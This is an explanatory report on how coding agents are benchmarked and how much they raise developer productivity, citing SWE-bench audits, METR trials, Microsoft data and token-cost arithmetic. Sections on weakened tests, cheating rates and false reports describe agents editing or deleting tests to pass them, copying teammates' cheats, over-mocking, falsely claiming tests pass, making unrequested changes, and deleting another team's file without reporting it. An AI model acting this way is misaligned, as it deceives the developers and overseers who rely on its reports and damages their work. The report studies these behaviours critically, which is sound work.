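Tests of coding models have changed along with the way people use them. In 2021 OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each one gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs tests on the result. This is close to asking a chatbot for a self-contained function, with no project to search and no other files to break. By 2024 the best models solved more than 90% of the problems, so HumanEval was no longer useful for comparing them.

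SWE-bench, from 2023, moved to real issues in whole repositories. Its hidden tests are of two kinds, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains:

- tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue
- regression tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards

In the web shop, a test that compares the invoice with the checkout total would be a regression test, because the two amounts match before and after the correct fix. Without that test, a patch that changed only `checkout.py` would pass the benchmark.

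Some of the original tasks were unfair, for example because the description was too vague. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers checking each task. The 500 it kept, called SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of coding agents.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

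- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the solution that the task didn't require.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One task is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. A model that solves the problem but uses any other function name fails before the tests start.

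The other problem was that models had been trained on some of the answers. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, and vendors train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models for memorized content on every task, and each could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes.

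These two faults are worse together, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so small differences between leading models near 80% may partly reflect memorization.

Epoch AI, a research group, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still runs it. Epoch earlier estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty, which looks too low after OpenAI's audit. Scores can also be misleading if an agent looks up the human fix, so Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the project history from after the issue. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this kind of cheating "solution contamination".

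OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

A model that failed every broken task could score no more than about 70%, so roughly ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, a fault human reviewers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. Others have tests that are too strict, which makes models look worse than they are. A single pass rate combines both errors, so nobody can tell from it which is larger.

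### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Even perfect tests wouldn't check most of what a maintainer looks for. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a model or a person had written each change, and they decided whether to accept it or request revisions, as they would in their normal work.

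Reviewers don't always agree about good code, so the experiment also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. To allow for this, the comparison divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. A merge rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points. About half of the changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge. Some only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue.

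This is good evidence that a test score overstates how much usable code an agent produces, but it doesn't show that agents can't do better. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to the review, while a human contributor usually gets several rounds. On the other hand, the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap may well be different today.

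Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, has built a benchmark called FrontierCode to test whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for the first version from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on one issue, and its patch is then checked against hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, which covers style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour.

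The current version came out on October 27, 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says that its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
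| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

The six models score within eight points of each other on the older version, but their scores span nearly 22 points on the newer one. Larger tasks seem to reveal differences between models that score almost equally on smaller ones. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its new Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in the company's own comparison.

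That figure is an average score, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Each criterion has a weight, and a patch that fails a blocking criterion gets 0. Suppose the web shop's maintainer gives five points for correct totals everywhere, which is a blocking criterion, three for a new test of half-cent prices and two for leaving unrelated code alone. The one-line fix in `money.py` would score 70% if the agent didn't add a test. The patch in `checkout.py` would score 0, however tidy it was, because invoices would still be wrong. An average of 49.1% could mean that about half the patches are perfect and the rest score 0, or that most are decent but need more work.

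### Merge rates on GitHub

Real pull requests are a less artificial test than benchmarks. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. The .NET team's figures for Copilot's remote agent show a lower rate, with 535 of 878 pull requests merged (61%), but this difference doesn't establish that Claude Code writes better code.

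Merge rates leave out changes that developers discard before opening a pull request, so the same agent can have different merge rates on different teams. Suppose two teams use the same agent on the same 100 tasks, and it produces a good change for 60 of them. The first team lets the agent open a pull request every time, and reviewers merge the 60 good ones, for a merge rate of 60%. Developers on the second team check each change before submitting it and discard 30 of the 40 bad ones. Reviewers then see 70 pull requests and merge the same 60, for a merge rate of 86%.

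Something similar probably explains part of the gap between 61% and 83.8%. A developer who runs Claude Code in a terminal can discard a poor attempt or correct it by hand before anyone else sees it, while a remote agent usually opens its pull request before a developer has checked the work. A team that uses agents only for small repairs should also have a higher merge rate than one that tries them on everything, and some projects are stricter about what they merge. A fair comparison would give different agents the same tasks and count every attempt, including the discarded ones.

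A merged change can still have faults that show up later. Code in the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied also grew more complex after agents were introduced.

### How errors add up in long tasks

If every step of a task succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. At 99% per step, 50 steps all succeed about 60% of the time:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
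|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

Agents do finish tasks that take thousands of tool calls, though by this arithmetic they almost never should. They can do so because a mistake in one step doesn't have to ruin the result. If an edit breaks the program, the compiler or a test reports an error, and the agent can correct it in the next step.

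Extending the formula shows how much this helps. Suppose 1% of steps contain a mistake, tests reveal 90% of the mistakes, and the agent repairs 90% of those, so it fixes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its mistakes. The share of steps that leave a lasting mistake falls from 1% to 0.19%, and the chance of completing 50 steps without one rises from 60% to 91%. For 500 steps, it rises from less than 1% to 39%. These rates are invented, but they show why a good test suite can help as much as a better model on a long task. If tests revealed only half of the mistakes, the chance for 50 steps would rise only to about 76%.

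One failed step can also make later steps more likely to fail. In the SWE-agent experiments, one failed attempt at an edit made the agent much less likely to ever get it right. A misunderstanding at the start is worse, because every later step builds on it. If an agent decides that the missing cent is a display problem, it may make 50 flawless edits to the wrong part of the shop's code. The agent's own tests may not catch the mistake, since they can contain the same misunderstanding.

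### Weakened tests and too many mocks

An agent that can edit the code can usually edit the tests as well. Told to make the checkout test pass, it could fix the rounding, or it could change one number in the test:

```python
assert checkout(mug_order) == Decimal("3.82")  # the test used to expect 3.83
```

The test now passes, but the customer still pays the wrong amount. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying an automatic check without doing the work the check was meant to measure. Agents can also delete a failing test, skip it, or write code that returns the expected answer only for the values in the test.

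The wording of a task can encourage agents to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on teams of agents, with six leading models and 20,111 agents in all. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. This instruction makes passing the tests sound like the whole job, so 33% is not a rate for everyday programming, but developers often write something quite similar, such as "make the tests pass".

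Vaid's other results matter for teams of agents that share a record of their work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different task, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Removing a rejected cheat from the shared record is probably safer than leaving it there labeled as rejected.

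Tests can also be weak from the start. A mock is a stand-in that a test uses in place of a real part of the program. Mocks are often useful. A test of the web shop shouldn't charge a real credit card, so it replaces the payment service with a mock that always answers "paid". The trouble starts when the test replaces the very code it should be checking:

```python
def test_checkout():
    with patch("pricing.round_cents", return_value=Decimal("3.83")):
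        assert checkout(mug_order) == Decimal("3.83")
```

The `patch` line replaces `round_cents` with a mock that always returns $3.83, so the test passes whether the rounding rule is faulty, correct or absent.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked for mocks in more than 1.2 million commits from 2025, of which agents had written or co-written 48,563. Agents touched test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other authors. Among commits that touched test files, 36% of those by agents added at least one mock, compared with 26% of the others.

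The study counts mocks by looking for names such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", so it doesn't distinguish sensible mocks from harmful ones. Agents may also work on different kinds of code from humans. Some commits in the non-agent group probably contain AI-written code that left no trace, which would make the real difference larger. The results show that agents use more mocks, but it's still unclear whether they use too many. Hora and Robbes suggest putting rules about mocks into the project's instruction file. A reviewer can do a simpler check by undoing the fix and rerunning the new test, because a test that still passes isn't testing the fix.

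### False reports and unrequested changes

An agent's final message is also text from the model and can be wrong. The agent may report that all tests pass when it ran only one, or that a feature is finished when part of it is an empty stand-in like those in the Bun rewrite. The easiest protection is to rerun the tests outside the agent's control, as Stripe does, and judge the change by the result.

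Agents also make changes nobody asked for. In the web shop, an agent asked to fix `round_cents` might also rename three functions and update a library. Each change might be reasonable, but the diff grows from one line to hundreds, and the fix is harder to find.

Overeagerness seems to be what annoys users most. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, sorted by a language model into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of them, destructive actions for 17.2% and tampering with tests for only 1.2%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people can complain only about what they notice. Test tampering is probably more common than 1.2% suggests, because a weakened test is easier to miss than a deleted folder and can sit in a project for months. The collection rates 78.8% of the incidents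 as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe.

### How often agents cheat

A controlled test gives a better comparison between models than complaints do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in early December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, and the results range from 0.8% to 62.8%:

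| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

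The order of the best models is uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which includes the results of several models ranked near it. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the vendor is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves.

These percentages don't predict how often an agent will cheat on a team's own tasks. Scenarios written to measure cheating probably offer more tempting shortcuts than normal work does, and not all of them involve code. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. The table is most useful for choosing a model for work that nobody will watch closely. A model that cheats in half of its runs on this test is a poor choice for such work, even if it otherwise writes excellent code.

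### Handing over the whole issue or working in steps

In most of the tests above, the agent works alone. Kumar and colleagues (2025) instead observed 19 developers using Cursor's agent on real issues. The developers resolved about half of the issues. According to Robbes and colleagues' summary of the study, developers who handed over the whole task succeeded less often than those who split it into subtasks. The main obstacle was the agent's lack of project-specific knowledge, including things developers know but have never written down. Supplying that knowledge improved the results.

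Checking the work in smaller steps can reduce how much has to be redone. Suppose the agent attempts the same 50-step task, with 99% success per step and no tests, and the developer always recognises a bad result. If the developer checks only at the end and the agent starts over whenever the result is wrong, the agent needs about 83 steps on average to get a good result. If the developer checks after every ten steps and the agent repeats only the faulty ten, it needs about 55. This takes between five and six reviews on average instead of between one and two, but each covers a much smaller change.

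Working in steps also gives the developer a chance to correct a misunderstanding that no test would reveal. After the agent's first few searches of the web shop's code, the developer could mention that invoices must always match the checkout total, which would rule out the patch in `checkout.py`.

The study is small, and the developers chose their own way of working. Those who split up their tasks may have already understood the issues better, which would have helped them with any tool. The study also used agents from 2025. Current agents can do much more of a clear task without help, as the large rewrites show, though the agents in those rewrites had an old program to copy.

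## Do developers get more done with agents than with chat?

On balance, the evidence suggests that agents help developers get more done, but by much less than the extra code they produce would imply. Few studies compare agents with chat directly. Most compare AI with no AI, or measure what happens when developers add agents to the tools they already use. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 productivity-related measures, although a typical study uses only five.

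### Twenty students with both tools

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison. In April and May 2025, 20 students each spent 40 minutes working with GitHub Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order. All of them used Copilot regularly but had never used an agent. Three quarters had at least three years of professional programming experience. Copilot also offers autocomplete, but the students mostly had its chat write the code and then ran the code themselves, so the study comes close to comparing chat with an agent.

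The students completed 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. With 20 students, that is about five correct solutions versus twelve. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is very uncertain.

Among the correct solutions, students spent 25.1 minutes on a task with Copilot. With the agent, they spent 12.5 minutes reading its output and writing instructions. Including the time the agent worked by itself, the task took 27.9 minutes, so the agent halved the students' time on the task but didn't finish it any sooner.

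Whether that counts as getting more done depends on what the developer does with the other 15 minutes. Participants in the study had nothing else to do, and one student complained of "just kind of sitting there". At work, a developer could review a colleague's code or start a second agent, though switching between tasks takes effort.

The time figures leave out every failed attempt, so Copilot's average is based on about five solutions. A student who would have needed an hour with Copilot ran out of time and isn't counted, which probably makes Copilot look faster than it was.

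Much of the saving came from chores, such as installing the right version of Python and the necessary libraries before changing a project. One student spent about eight minutes on this with Copilot, while students using the agent rarely had to mention it. The agent also let students solve the two data-analysis tasks, which they couldn't finish in time without it. Both tasks involved collecting figures from the web.

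The study has several limits:

- There were only six tasks, all set in advance. Chen and colleagues chose ones that OpenHands had failed to solve alone, so that a person's help would matter.
- The students were working in code they didn't know, where an agent's ability to search helps most. A developer who already knows that `money.py` contains the shop's rounding rule has less to gain.
- Three of the four researchers worked for the company that makes OpenHands.
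- The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

Despite their results, the students generally preferred to keep using Copilot. A small majority said they understood its output better. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also reports that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

A much-cited trial from the same period seems to point the other way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to the summary in METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

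The two studies don't contradict each other. METR compared working with AI to working without it, and its developers knew their projects well, so they had less need for a tool to find things for them. The trial also used AI tools from early 2025, including Cursor, so its 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe a second trial, which began in August 2025. It had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The table shows how much longer or shorter tasks took with AI, so a minus sign means that AI saved time:

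| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish that AI saved time. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

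A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each, so the total falls from 40 hours to 28, a saving of 30%. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven fall from 28 hours to 25, and the measured saving is only 11%.

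METR therefore thinks the true gain is probably larger than the figure in the table, and that developers in early 2026 were gaining more from AI than a year before. That seems right, but the trial can't measure how much more. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some developers off. Those who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

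METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design, run in the second half of 2026. Everyone had eight hours for the same task, speeding up a program that trains a language model, so nobody could hold back tasks. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

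The pilot compares two models on a single task, so it can't show whether developers get more done with agents than with chat. But if changing the model can nearly double the speed of the work, any productivity figure from 2025 is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

### Microsoft's rollout of terminal agents

Many Microsoft engineers began using Claude Code and Copilot CLI in early 2026, when they already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and editor agent. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) therefore measures what a terminal agent adds to those tools. This is closer to the choice most developers face than a comparison with no AI. It may understate the effect of moving from chat alone to an agent, because some of these engineers were probably already using the editor agent.

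The researchers studied active engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5. To estimate how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, they built a statistical model from engineers who never used either one, based on 15 months of earlier data. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the model predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

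The engineers decided for themselves whether to try the tools, which could exaggerate the effect. Someone about to start a big coding project has more reason to try a new agent, and would have merged more pull requests anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked their model by running the same analysis as if the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025. In this placebo test, they found a change of −1.1%, with an interval of −10.6% to +8.6%, so the model doesn't seem to produce large gains where there was no rollout. But the test can't rule out that the adopters had more coding to do from January on, which may be why some of them tried the tools then.

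The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the tools. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more when they used one on five or more. The researchers treat this pattern as an association, not as proof of cause. An engineer who spends most of a week on holiday or in meetings uses the agent less and also merges less, whatever the agent contributes, so the 50.1% figure can't be taken as the effect of daily use.

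All three work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. They disclose this, and it matters most for the comparison between Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks when they didn't, compared with 11.4% more for Claude Code. The researchers suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI suited the way Microsoft works. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the gap is weak evidence that Copilot CLI is the better product.

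Merged pull requests also vary in size. If agents make it easier to split one large change into three small ones, the count triples but the amount of work stays the same. The study didn't measure code quality.

### Public projects that adopted agents

Results are less favorable in studies of public GitHub projects, which compare projects that adopted a tool with similar projects that didn't, before and after adoption.

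Agarwal and colleagues studied projects that began receiving pull requests from agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. In 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI tools, commits rose by 36.3% on average. In 117 projects that had already used AI editors, they rose by 3.1%. These 117 projects made more commits than expected for the first few months, but by the sixth month they seemed to be making fewer.

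*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to study 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that.

Both studies found that code became harder to follow, as measured by a complexity score that a program calculates from features such as conditions nested inside other conditions. Part of the increase came from having more code. When He and colleagues allowed for the size of each project, Cursor's effect on complexity fell from 42% to about 9%. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, complexity in projects that had used AI editors before agents was already higher than expected two months before the first agent arrived, so agents can't have caused all of the rise in those projects.

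| Study | Who adopted | Change in output | Change in complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers with chat and editor tools, early 2026 | +24% merged pull requests over four months | Not measured |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Public projects new to AI, mostly 2025 | +36% commits | +35% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Public projects with earlier AI editors, mostly 2025 | +3% commits | +43% |
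| He and colleagues | Public projects adopting Cursor, 2024–25 | +55% commits in the first month, no gain after the second | +42% |

### Why the field studies disagree

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects with AI editors had already made the easy gains, so agents had little to add. But Microsoft's engineers also had AI editors, and they merged 24% more pull requests with agents. The 3% estimate is also very uncertain. Based on the study's standard error, the true effect could range from a 14% fall to a 23% rise, which overlaps with Microsoft's interval. The projects with AI editors were also larger and more popular than those without, and large projects may merge changes more slowly whatever tools they use.

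Hao He and colleagues consider whether messier code slowed the Cursor projects down. In their data, projects did add less code after complexity had gone up. But they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out the gain from Cursor, and it rose by 42%, so added complexity can explain only part of the decline.

They think many developers stopped using Cursor once the novelty wore off. A project counted as an adopter from the moment someone added a Cursor instruction file, even if nobody opened Cursor again. The gain lasted in months when developers were still editing those files. This supports the idea, but not strongly, because developers who are editing a project's instruction files are probably busy with the project in general.

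Volunteers can abandon a tool more easily than employees, who may have a licence, training and colleagues who use it. At Microsoft, engineers' odds of continuing to use Copilot CLI were 66% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had used it recently than if none had.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that project averages fall as a tool spreads from its keenest users to less interested ones. This doesn't fit the Cursor data well. The typical project had only three contributors, so the tool had few people to spread to. The gain also faded in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits.

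Their other explanation, that the tools of 2026 are better, is more plausible given how far models improved between the two studies. Having an agent at all seems to matter less than how good the tools are. Cursor introduced its agent mode in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, but He and colleagues got much the same results for projects that adopted Cursor before and after those dates.

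Better models and steadier use are therefore the most likely reasons for the larger and longer gain at Microsoft, but these studies can't separate the two. Repeating the Cursor study on public projects that adopted agents in 2026 would help. If the gains lasted there too, better tools would be the more likely cause, but if they faded again, the difference would probably come from working for a company.

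### More commits, but few extra releases

Commits and pull requests are steps towards software that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from the first lines of code to a release (a numbered version offered to users). They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active one year earlier.

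Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work under a developer's supervision brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases rose far less, by 10% with autocomplete and 30% with all three kinds of tool. By these figures, adding both kinds of agent to autocomplete doubled commits but raised releases by only about 18%.

The study has no separate figure for chat, because developers use chatbots on many sites and for many things besides code. Some developers in the comparison group had probably used chat too, since those matched with agent adopters were working in 2024. The results for agents are therefore probably in part a comparison with chat, but nobody can say how large a part.

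A 180% rise in commits looks impossible to reconcile with Microsoft's 24% rise in pull requests. Part of the difference is in the arithmetic. Demirer and colleagues calculated a percentage for each developer and then averaged the percentages, so occasional contributors count as much as full-time ones. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average of their increases is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The study did find larger effects among less active developers. Commits are also smaller than pull requests, and in this study the gains shrank at nearly every step from code to release:

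| Measure | Increase with supervised agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with new human effort. If an agent multiplies the earlier stage's output by A, and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

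Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the one before it, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort such as reviewing and planning. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means extra code replaces very little of that effort.

If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, because the same people still have to check the code and decide what to release. The gain shrinks further at each later stage. The formula holds human effort fixed, which understates the gain for a real team, since people who write less code can spend more time on reviews.

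In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that both AI assistants and agents made coding more productive, but that the gains didn't fully translate into software output. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen moderately since mid-2025 across four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

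### Why time saved overstates value

People who use agents report much larger gains than most of these studies find. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

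There are good reasons to discount both figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who like AI may have been more willing to reply. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

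The gain in speed differs from the gain in value because agents change which tasks people do, which is called task substitution. Suppose the web shop's developer has an agent build a chart of every rounding error from the past year. The chart takes half an hour, but would have taken ten hours by hand. The developer spends the other seven and a half hours of the day on ordinary work, at the usual speed.

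If we measure productivity by time saved, the developer did 17.5 hours of work in eight, so AI more than doubled their productivity. But nobody would have spent ten hours on that chart. If it is worth about as much as one hour of ordinary work, the day produced 8.5 hours' worth of value, a gain of about 6%.

METR found something similar among its own staff. A researcher there collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions that seven staff members had run in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the researcher divided that estimate by the time the staff member spent. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

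The researcher regards these figures as a rough upper limit on the true gain. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and found that about three and a half, accounting for 47% of the estimated time, were work that nobody would have done without AI. The model also tended to estimate longer times than people did. The sessions also leave out everything the staff did without Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast for half of an eight-hour day and at normal speed for the other half does 20 hours of work, an overall gain of 2.5 times rather than four.

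The person with the largest time saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Working on several tasks at once is much harder with copy and paste. If agents have a large advantage over chat, it may well come from running several together. METR's trials had developers work on one task at a time, so they may not have measured most of that advantage. But the extra agents may have been doing the less valuable tasks.

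Epoch AI applied the same kind of estimate to 41 core contributors to Codex. On 8% of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work that would have taken an engineer without AI more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure is based on only 101 days, about two of which passed the 24-hour mark, but the share rose clearly in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

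### Why lines of code overstate it even more

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In a July note, Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this might mean for a researcher's total output. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI speeds up nothing else. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that went on coding, then

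increase in total output = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

So even if every new line were as useful as the old ones, eight times the code would mean less than three times the output.

The new lines may well be less useful. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. If AI now writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same result, which is Kwa's rough middle estimate, Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines shrinks to about 4.4-fold. The formula then gives an increase in output of about 2.1 times.

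Agents also produce code that hardly anyone needs. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check. Kwa's central estimate of the productivity gain for Anthropic's researchers is about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with it. Those researchers work at a leading AI company and have early access to its models, so most programmers probably gain less.

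## What does each way of working cost?

A question in a chat window usually costs a cent or two in tokens, while a long agent run can cost several dollars. Developers on flat subscriptions may never see these costs, but vendors have been moving towards charging by the token. For ordinary changes, people's time still costs much more than the tokens.

### Why an agent uses so many tokens

The harness resends the whole conversation with every call. Suppose the starting prompt has c tokens, and each call adds g tokens of replies and tool results. The first call sends c tokens, the next c + g, the one after that c + 2g, and so on. Over n calls, the total input is

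nc + gn(n − 1)/2

Take a run of 50 calls with a starting prompt of 20,000 tokens and 3,000 tokens added per call:

50 × 20,000 + 3,000 × 50 × 49/2 = 4,675,000 tokens

Only 167,000 of these tokens are new (the starting prompt plus 49 additions of 3,000). The other 96% are repeated. At $5 per million tokens, the run costs about $23.40, while a single chat question of 3,000 tokens costs 1.5 cents. These figures exclude output tokens and any fee for writing to a cache.

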